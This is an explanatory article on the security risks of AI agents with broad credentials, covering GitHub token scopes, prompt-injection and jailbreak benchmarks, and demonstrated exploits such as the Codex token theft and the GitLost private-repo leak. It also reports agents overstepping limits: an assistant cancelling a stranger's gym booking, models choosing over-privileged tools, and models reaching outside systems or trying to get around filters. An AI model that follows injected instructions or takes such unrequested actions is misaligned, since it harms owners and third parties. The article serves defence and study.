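# AI agents with broad credentials: what happens when an agent that can change code, move money or call other services is compromised

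## What does it mean for an agent to hold broad credentials?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool might read a file, open a pull request (a proposed code change), send a payment or call another company's service. Services restrict who can do these things, so whoever sets up the agent gives it a credential, a secret or token that a service accepts as proof that the caller may act. A broad credential permits much more than the task needs.

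The surplus permissions may go unused for months. They start to matter when the agent is compromised, meaning that its actions or its credentials serve someone other than its owner. Whoever controls the agent can then do everything its credentials permit, including things the owner never had in mind. An agent's reach, which security writers call the blast radius, is everything it could read, change or spend if compromised.

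### From a request to an action

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) of one repository on GitHub, a service that hosts code. The program that runs the assistant sends the request to a language model, along with a list of tools and a description of each. The model replies with a structured call, which is only text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the repository's owner and name. The program passes the call to the software behind the tool, which is often a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents find and use tools. That software attaches a credential and sends a request to GitHub. GitHub checks the credential, carries out the request and returns a result. The program adds the result to the model's input, and the model either picks another tool or writes its answer.

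This loop has four parties, which may all be separate: the user who wanted something done, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the security problem to this separation. GitHub, for example, receives a token and a request, but not the user's original wording or the model's reasons for choosing that call. The model doesn't need to see the token to use it, and it usually can't see how much authority its tools have, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out. Whoever issued the credential set that authority, perhaps months earlier and for a different job.

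### Keys, tokens and scopes

Credentials come in several forms. An API key is a long string that a service issues to an account and that a program sends with each request. It often grants all of the account's rights. An OAuth token lets an application act for a user without ever handling the user's password. The user logs in to the service and approves the permissions listed on a consent screen, and the service then issues the token to the application. A GitHub user can also create a personal access token by hand and paste it into a tool's settings. A service account belongs to software rather than a person, and has its own permissions and its own keys or tokens to authenticate with.

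Most of these keys and tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, without proof of identity. For example, GitHub's command-line login requires a username and a token, but according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the username isn't used to authenticate the caller. A stranger with a copy of the token can therefore use it just as its owner can.

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which determines what that caller may do. A bearer token tends to blur the two. Surapani and colleagues keep them separate because each can fail alone. A service may correctly identify the agent that sent a request and still have no grounds for thinking that the agent may take that action on the user's behalf. A valid token authenticates the caller, but it specifies what the caller may do only as precisely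 as its scope allows.

A scope is the set of operations and resources that a credential permits. On GitHub, scopes limit a token and never add to its owner's rights, as GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains. A token with an administrator's scope gives no administrative power if the person who made it is not an administrator. What a token can do is therefore the overlap of two sets:

permitted actions = (what the user may do) ∩ (what the token's scope covers)

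A wide scope may therefore be fairly harmless on a new employee's token but dangerous on the token of someone who can change every repository in the company, even though the scope has the same name on both.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a program should operate with only the privileges its job requires. Security engineers still call this principle least privilege.

### Whose credential is it?

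Owners usually give an agent credentials in one of three ways. The quickest is to let it use a person's credential, since that person already has access to everything the work involves. This is delegation, the passing of authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. The agent can then do whatever the person can, within the limits of the credential's scope. GitHub describes personal access tokens as a way for users to act on their own behalf. For an organisation's resources or long-running integrations, it recommends a GitHub App, which is software with its own permissions. Security is one reason. Another is that a personal token stops working when its user loses access, so an agent that runs on an employee's token may stop on the day the employee leaves.

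A shared service account avoids that problem and creates another. If five agents use the account, its permissions have to cover the needs of all five, and each agent then holds what the other four need as well. (Sharing also makes it hard to tell from the logs which agent did what.)

The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity. Microsoft recommends this in guidance that Parkinson and colleagues cite. An administrator can then fit the permissions to that agent's job, but a separate identity doesn't limit them automatically. An agent with its own account and full rights over every system in the company still has a broad credential.

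### One summary, forty tools

Parkinson and colleagues use the GitHub assistant as their running example. The user connects the assistant through GitHub's own MCP server and authenticates with a "classic" personal access token that has the "repo" scope. To summarise the open issues of one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository. The token gives it roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository the user can access.

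These figures match the server's documentation. The version that GitHub (2026) released in June has 41 tools in its default set. Sixteen of them make changes, such as merging pull requests, pushing or deleting files, and creating repositories. Two of the 41 require a scope for reading organisation membership, which "repo" does not include. According to GitHub's (2026) announcement of the feature, the server has since January checked the scopes of a classic token and hidden the tools that those scopes do not allow, so the assistant would see 39.

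Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as the set of operation–resource pairs that it can bring about, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. By this definition, the gap between the 2 tools that the summary needs and the 39 available by default is bigger than it looks, because many tools can act on more than one repository. Thirty of the default tools act on a repository that the caller names. For a user who owns 50 repositories, that makes 1,500 pairs of tool and repository, of which the summary needs two.

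The figure of 1,500 is incomplete because the token permits more than the tools do. Its "repo" scope also covers changes to collaborators, team memberships and webhooks (automatic notices that GitHub sends to an outside address when something happens in a repository), none of which the default tools can make. Someone who steers the agent through its tools is limited to what those tools can do, but someone who copies the token can use the whole scope by sending requests to GitHub directly. Likewise, the server's read-only mode removes the agent's tools for making changes but doesn't reduce what the token permits.

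Since 2022, GitHub has offered fine-grained personal access tokens, which can be narrower than its classic tokens. A fine-grained token can be limited to reading the issues in a single repository, without access to the repository's contents (GitHub, 2022). It can also read every public repository on the site, but this hardly matters because anyone can. An assistant that summarizes issues needs almost exactly this access, and a classic token would give it more than it needs.

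### Why grants come out broad

One reason an agent may hold broad credentials is that its tasks vary. A user who asks an assistant for a summary may next ask it to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and then to work in another repository. A fixed set of permissions that covers all of these tasks will be broader than any one of them requires.

A programmer also has to decide how much access an ordinary program needs, but knows in advance which calls it will make. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's plan is often incomplete when its owner grants it authority. The agent may discover which file or service it needs only after reading the result of an earlier step. There may also be several routes to the same goal, and permission for one may not cover another. An owner who wants the job done therefore has good reason to grant more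 access than the agent may turn out to need.

An owner who underestimates how much access an agent needs finds out at once, because the agent fails or stops to ask. Parkinson and colleagues expect people to approve large increases in authority just to get on with their work. They cite a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether users approved many requests they should have refused or whether nearly all the requests were routine. But it does mean that prompts rarely stop anything, so an owner who replaces them with a broad grant will notice little change on most days apart from fewer interruptions.

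Sometimes the owner has no narrower option. An OAuth app that needs to read a user's private code on GitHub must also get permission to change it. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* states that "you can't scope source code access to read-only". A user also cannot use a fine-grained token to contribute to a public project without being a member, or to work across several organisations at once. GitHub calls classic tokens less secure and recommends fine-grained ones wherever possible, but some of these tasks require a classic token.

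### How common is the excess?

Parkinson and colleagues support their claim that least privilege is rare in practice by citing a study in which 99.8% of GitHub workflows were over-privileged. The study, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), covered 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for instance to test new code, not an AI agent. When data collection ended in 2021, a workflow had write access to its repository by default, and an author who wanted less had to add a "permissions" field to the file. About 900 workflows had the field, and 62% of those were limited to read access. The 99.8% includes every other workflow in the study.

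The 99.8% figure therefore measures how many authors left a default alone. The researchers didn't compare what each workflow could do with what it needed to do, and some workflows do need write access. They also found their repositories by looking for events that GitHub's automation account had generated, which they acknowledge misses repositories whose workflows never update anything or interact with GitHub's interfaces. The sample therefore leans towards workflows with some use for write access, so "over-privileged" is too strong a word for the whole 99.8%.

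The finding about human behaviour still holds. When permissions were broad by default and an optional field could restrict them, almost nobody used the field. More people use it now, but they are still a minority. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no explicit permissions in 71.2% of the workflows it analysed. A 2023 Microsoft analysis, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite, comes closer to comparing the permissions held with those needed. Identities in the cloud systems it covered used only 1% of their permissions. However, a permission that nobody used during the period studied may still be needed once a year.

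*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent with more access than it needs will leave the excess unused. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six simulated tools, any of which can do the job. Three of the tools have modest permissions and three have far more. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's reporting manager. The modest tools go through the normal personnel system, with its checks and logs, while one of the powerful tools writes straight to the employee database and another uses master credentials to update every company directory at once. The agent has five turns, and the researchers count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones.

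Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, so the figure Parkinson and colleagues quote is accurate. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did it in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%.

But the quoted figure comes from a test in which Yang and colleagues deliberately made the modest tools fail, with temporary errors such as a lost connection, to see whether the agent would try again or turn to a more powerful one. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

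Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October and found that the models used a powerful tool in 1.5% to 63.4% of them. Not every result replicated; Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the original study but 12.9% in the rerun. They also tested the three smallest models on a version in which the modest tools did not fail. Two of these, both Qwen models, used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios, compared with 56.6% and 63.4% when the modest tools failed. For those two models, at least, most use of powerful tools was a response to those failures.

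This may make the 30% figure too high for a day on which every service works, but real services do fail. The measure also misses some uses of powerful tools. If an agent tries each modest tool once and then uses a powerful one, the measure doesn't count it, even though every modest tool would have worked on a second attempt. If any use of a powerful tool counts, the rerun's rate for the model Kimi K2.5 rises from 18.0% to 87.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in just 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. In most tasks, it tried each modest tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Stopping is safe as far as privilege goes, but interruptions like this lead owners to grant more of it.

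## How does an agent end up acting against its owner?

An agent can be compromised in five main ways. Someone may manipulate the model into misbehaving, but a thief who copies the agent's key gets the same access without involving the model.

| Route | What the outsider controls | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The requests that the agent's user types | It complies with a request that it should refuse |
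| Prompt injection | Text that the agent reads while it works | It follows the text as if its owner had written it |
| Compromised tool or dependency | Software that the agent runs or calls | Often nothing |
| Theft of the credential | A copy of the key or token | Nothing; it need not even be running |
| Unrequested action | Nothing, as there is no outsider | It picks a harmful way to do what its user asked |

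A defence usually covers only some of these. For example, better training may help a model resist jailbreaks and injections but doesn't protect against a stolen key.

### The confused deputy

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are forms of a problem older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

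Hardy called a compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone misleads into using its legitimate authority, which they don't have themselves. An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it takes instructions in ordinary language and from more places. A customer who jailbreaks a shop's support agent to get a refund has no power to issue refunds, but the agent does. In a prompt injection, the instruction comes from someone who isn't a user, such as the author of an email or web page that the agent reads.

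(Not every jailbreak fits the pattern. Someone who jailbreaks an agent that runs on their own credential gains no new authority over the service.)

Sometimes an agent needs little misleading to act against its owner. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a hypothetical example. An agent that installs security patches has write access to the files on every company device. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The request looks harmless in itself because deleting old logs is routine when an authorized person asks for it, and the model may have no information about who is authorized.

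### How well do models refuse a bad request?

Developers train models to refuse requests that are harmful no matter who makes them, and they test whether the models do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests in which the model, working as a coding agent, was given 61 requests for things like malware, ten times each. It refused 89% of them without extra safeguards, and it helped with 99.82% of a matching set of sensitive but permitted requests. It also refused 93.75% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer.

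These rates are only a starting point, because a determined jailbreaker can rephrase a request many times. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports no jailbreak of critical severity. But reviewers found Mythos 5.1 "somewhat more susceptible" than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate.

Refusal tests also have little bearing on the firewall example. A model should refuse to write malware for anyone, but it should refuse to issue a refund or delete a log only when the person asking isn't authorized. A model that refuses every request for malware may therefore still issue a refund when an unauthorized person asks for one.

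### How often do injected instructions work?

Anthropic defines a prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in the results that an agent's tools return. Hidden text on one public page can reach every agent that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

The broadest recent comparison of models uses the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government testers and several AI developers. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios that involved coding, using tools and operating a computer. An attack succeeded if it caused an irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The benchmark keeps 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Anthropic reports how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once in 15 attempts:

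| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the figure was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had them, so the set-up probably didn't favour Claude.

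Anthropic acknowledges that testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may resist familiar attacks but fall to new ones. Anthropic's coding test therefore uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks as it goes. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 per model. About 45 (0.56%) succeeded against Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, compared with about 560 (7.03%) against Opus 4.8.

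Those 45 successes fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts on each scenario would have broken about 27 of them. Some tasks are therefore much more vulnerable than others, and an owner may not know which type their agent performs. Anthropic also ran the test with probes, which inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. With the probes on, the success rate fell to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios to 4.

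Shade knew the scenarios in advance and had 200 tries at each, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have neither advantage. But Shade had practised on earlier models and carried its attacks over to the new ones, whereas a real attacker can buy access to the new model and practise on that.

How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is operating. In February, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt (57.1% with safeguards). VentureBeat also reported that professional testers later attacked Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments and succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may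 have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios.

Opus 4.6 scored 0% in coding, while the newer Opus 4.8 scored 7.03%. A harder test seems a more likely explanation than a much worse model, but comparing numbers from different system cards is risky either way.

An attack success rate of zero needs careful interpretation. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode that replaces permission prompts with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then attacked the same mode and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, compares the two results without accusing anyone of dishonesty. The firm's 720 runs covered only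 72 situations, and Rehberger found another. His attack also never told the model to do anything harmful, so a model that ignored every injected command could still have been fooled.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests models on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but they fit with Rehberger's finding that people who set out to break a particular workflow often do better than a general test would predict.

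### Can training remove the problem?

The best argument for training is that it seems to be working. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate in the coding test fell by a factor of more than twelve. Strong attacks on an older model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That was a different benchmark, so the exact ratio to Opus 5's 2.0% means little, but the newer model again has the lower rate.

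Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in June that AI labs' training appears to make prompt injection attacks much harder. He was responding to a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts had failed. He still wouldn't recommend deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

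Training may not be enough to stop prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in the text it reads. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the web page it is reviewing as one sequence of text, and has to infer which parts are orders. A database can store a customer's message in a field that it never treats as a command, but a language model has no such field. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues on these grounds that models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, according to a post by SuperAlign. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

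Training makes wrong inferences rarer, but attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly or by reaching many agents at once. A planted page that compromised 0.2% of the agents that read it would compromise 2,000 out of a million. In the coding test, the improvement between the two models was much smaller against an attacker who could keep trying. The success rate per attempt fell more than twelvefold, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 23 to 13.

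Training seems able to reduce the problem but not to remove it, so it is useful for an owner to ask how much harm a rare failure would do. One successful attack in 500 attempts may be tolerable if the agent can only read public bug reports, but it is much harder to accept if the agent holds a token for every repository in the company.

### Compromised tools and dependencies

An outsider who controls one of an agent's tools can misuse that tool's access without persuading the model of anything. The model may pick the right tool for the right reason, and the tool then uses its access to do something else.

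The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an invented company whose agent sorts customer support tickets. The company adds a scheduling component from another firm, doesn't review its privileges properly and grants it broad access at start-up. An intruder takes over the component. Because the system relies on earlier permission decisions, the intruder can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and can then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A model better at rejecting suspicious instructions wouldn't have prevented this, because the component and the checks around it were at fault.

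The routes can overlap. Tools send text back to the model, so a malicious tool can also deliver a prompt injection. Models also use tool descriptions to decide which tool to call, and the guidance warns that they choose persuasively described tools more often.

Each time people add a tool from a public collection to their agent, they risk a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they chose to install. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a public repository of "skills" that let it control other applications. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a researcher named O'Reilly showed how easily someone could use this repository for such an attack. The same article describes a real supply-chain attack on an AI coding assistant.

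### Stolen credentials

Someone who copies a bearer token can use it without going through the agent, so training the model won't stop them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that organisations make such attacks easier when they go a long time without changing keys, share them between agents or protect them badly. Thieves can also take tokens in bulk from firms that store them for many customers.

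A less obvious place to find a key is in the prompts that agents send. Software can keep a tool's token away from the model, but a coding agent may still open a configuration file that contains a password. The file's contents then go to the company that runs the model.

Between July and November 2026, the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos put unique web links and credentials in about two million prompts, then watched for anyone who used them. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it meant that someone had read that prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (HD Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three companies that run models for others, further theft of prompts, and services that ignored a setting meant to stop them from keeping data.

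The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July and that none of the three companies knew about the intruders until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, Dragos had planted a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, each sent in a single request to a single provider. The thief captured every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived.

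The thief tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and further secrets, and attempted to create new users and keys to keep access. This produced tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The keys were bait, but they had travelled alongside real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the thief almost certainly copied those requests too.

Some of the theft required no break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace for AI services offered models at the lowest prices and recorded what customers sent. One of them took passwords from two prompts, tried to log in with them by hand and tested several of the planted AWS keys. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, has since dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (the addresses it sends requests to) from its list of those eligible for a no-retention guarantee. It found no breach of its own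 systems.

The study shows that thieves read prompts at some providers and use the keys in them. It doesn't give a theft rate across AI services, because the breaches affected particular companies during particular weeks. Still, thieves who breach any company that handles a prompt could steal the secrets in it.

Owners may have very little time to react. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operator who took 53 planted AWS credentials from decoy machines over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried to use the stolen credentials to run an AI model on Amazon's service. An owner who cancels a key the next morning can limit the damage, but the thief has already had a night to use it.

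### When nobody attacks

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked his OpenClaw assistant to book his morning gym classes. The assistant got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and Information Age reports that he asked whether the assistant could move him up. The assistant found that the booking software let one customer cancel another's reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list.

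Andrew moved from fourth to third. When he asked the assistant to undo what it had done, it replied that it couldn't add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The original blog post, since taken down, lacks some of the details in the ABC's story.

No outsider steered this assistant, so it would be odd to call it compromised in the ordinary sense. It got Andrew a better place on the list, but it did so by removing a stranger, which he hadn't asked for. In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew's question may have made things worse, because a person who is asked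 "can you move me up?" can look into it and answer without changing anything, whereas the assistant looked into it by making the change.

A narrower credential might not have helped either, because Andrew needed an account that could make and cancel bookings. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the fault was in the gym's software, which never checked that a booking belonged to the person cancelling it. An agent can therefore do more than its owner meant to allow if a service doesn't check permissions properly. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) summarises the Directorate's advice, which is to have a person approve an agent's actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved. A request to approve the cancellation would at least have given Andrew the chance to refuse.

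More serious cases have involved unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during security tests in which the models were supposed to attack simulated targets. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released versions. These cases are better evidence about faulty test environments than about how an assistant behaves on an ordinary errand.

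Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company, which is closer to everyday use, caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to gain illegitimate access to a service. Anthropic puts these attempts together at fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. But an agent can produce hundreds of outputs in one job, so a company that runs many agents could still see this happen fairly often.

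## What can a compromised agent do with access to code?

Programmers who share a program usually make their changes on a branch, a separate copy of the code, rather than in the main version. They then open a pull request to ask the maintainers to accept the changes. The maintainers read the changes and either merge the branch into the main version or close the request. During this process, an automated build usually compiles the program and runs its tests.

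An agent can take any of these steps if its credential allows it.

| Right | What it permits | What a compromised agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | Download a repository's files | Copy private code, and any passwords left in it |
| Push a branch | Store changed files outside the main version | Store harmful code, which does nothing until someone runs or merges it |
| Open a pull request | Propose a branch for merging | Propose harmful changes |
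| Approve a request | Record that a reviewer accepts it | Make a harmful change look reviewed |
| Merge a request | Put the change into the main version | Put harmful code into the product |
| Run the build | Execute code on a machine that may hold secrets | Steal the secrets |

On GitHub, permission to write a repository's contents covers both pushing a branch and merging one, and permission to write pull requests covers both opening and approving them. Software that creates a branch and opens a pull request from it needs both permissions, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. An agent whose owner expects it only to propose changes may therefore hold a token that could also merge them.

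Branch protection can prevent that. It lets an administrator set rules for an important branch, such as requiring someone other than the author to approve a change and the tests to pass before anyone can merge it.

GitHub also offers a way to withhold write permissions from the agent. Its Agentic Workflows feature runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a user filing an issue. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent can only read. To open a pull request or post a comment, it submits a structured request, and a separate job with its own permission carries it out.

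Many coding agents run with far fewer restrictions. The security foundation OWASP notes in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that agents now push branches by themselves, and that many developers let them act without asking for approval. Such an agent has all the developer's permissions.

### When is the right to propose changes dangerous?

Suppose an agent can only read one public repository and open pull requests there. Someone who compromises it learns nothing, because the code is already public, and can't change the product unless a maintainer agrees. An enggist description of GitHub's design mentions that a misled agent could still swamp maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests. That would waste their time, but they could close the requests and switch the agent off.

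If the owner also lets the agent read the company's private repositories, a compromised agent can use its existing write access to publish private code in a pull request or comment on the public repository. The code is public as soon as the agent posts it, even if nobody merges the pull request. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out.

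Builds are another danger because they often need secrets, such as a key to a cloud account or a token for publishing releases. A build runs whatever code is on the branch, so someone who can change that code may be able to reach the secrets. By default, pull requests from GitHub's Agentic Workflows don't start a build. This keeps an agent's code away from the secrets until someone decides to run it, but the first person to review a change may have no test results.

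The default doesn't help when the agent runs inside a build that holds secrets. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported this problem in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent as a step in an automated build. The build's secrets could leak when the agent processed untrusted text from GitHub. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, according to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*.

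### The Codex flaw

For each task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex copies the user's repository into a new container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's computers, and logs in to GitHub with a short-lived OAuth token. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that Codex didn't properly check one piece of text from the repository before using it in a command. An outsider could exploit this to run commands inside the container and steal the token. The attacker didn't have to mislead the model, because the flaw was in the software around it.

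What a thief could do with the token depended on the permissions the user had given Codex. In companies that had granted Codex broad permissions, a thief could have moved from one repository to others, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). The thief would have needed some access to a repository first, but could then have stolen tokens from several of the people who worked on it.

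The short lifetime of the token turned out to be a weak defence. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* describes how the researchers noticed that the token expired quickly and looked for a way to use it in time. They automated the attack, and it worked. Expiry protects an owner against someone who finds an old token in a log file next month. It does much less against a program that is already running in the container while the token is valid. (It does limit how long a thief can keep going, unless they use the time to obtain something more lasting.)

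BeyondTrust told OpenAI about the flaw in December 2025 and published its findings in March 2026, after OpenAI had fixed it by improving its checks on the text. OpenAI also reduced the scope and lifetime of the tokens, which should limit the damage from future flaws. The attack was a demonstration by researchers, and neither SiliconANGLE nor SecurityWeek reports any victims.

### The leak through GitHub's Agentic Workflows

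In July, the security company Noma demonstrated a different kind of leak that did depend on misleading the model. Levi's *GitLost*, named after the vulnerability, describes a workflow that started whenever someone was assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Noma's researchers filed an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a colleague but contained a prompt injection. The agent fetched an introductory file from a private repository and posted it in a public comment. An attacker could have done this without any credential, since anyone can file an issue on most public repositories.

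Noma tested the method on its own repositories, so no company lost anything (Expert Insights, *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*, 2026). *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed case of anyone using it on a real target by September.

It is debatable whether this was a flaw in GitHub's product. Noma calls it a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights attributes it to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that the researchers could bypass with the right wording. The documentation supports Expert Insights on permissions. According to GitHub, an agentic workflow can read other repositories only with a personal access token that covers them, so somebody had to add that access.

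A sensible owner might well give the agent access to another repository, since an agent that answers bug reports may need to read a shared library there. The owner might do this without considering that the agent could also publish what it reads. Separating the agent from the job that writes wouldn't prevent this, because the owner set up the workflow to post comments.

Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), argues that a private repository was only ever an organisational boundary, not a security one, and that it held while every reader was a human employee. This slightly overstates the case, since GitHub does keep strangers out of private repositories, but it fairly describes what happens once an agent that takes requests from strangers can read those repositories.

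The fix is less clear than for Codex. Noma says no change to the code can solve the problem, and it proposed a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. In July, The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub hadn't added one. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a post by a data security vendor, says GitHub did update its documentation after the disclosure. Both may be right if the update came after The Next Web's report.

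GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on October 28, with added protections. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) describes new isolated environments designed to prevent leaks when a workflow spans several repositories. Workflow authors can also require a person to review the agent's output before any job writes it to GitHub. A reviewer who saw a private file in a draft comment could probably stop it, but a team that must read every comment first loses much of the benefit of automatic replies.

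These protections depend on how each team configures its workflow. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), they don't cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission or jobs that a team has built itself. An owner can get stronger protection by limiting the agent's token to repositories whose contents could safely become public.

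### Three agents in their makers' own repositories

The attacks that Elad Meged of Novee Security presented at the Black Hat security conference in August are harder to blame on the owner's configuration. Meged tested Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in their makers' own GitHub repositories with the default settings, according to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026). In each case, an outsider could start the attack by filing an issue.

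| Agent | What Meged demonstrated | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Running commands on the build machine, reading its files and taking GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Anthropic issued a series of patches |
| Gemini CLI | Taking credentials that could have led to tampering with software that others install | Google changed what the agent trusts when it runs without a person present |
| Codex | Planting instructions in one stage of a workflow that a later stage with more privileges then trusted | OpenAI split the stages into isolated jobs |

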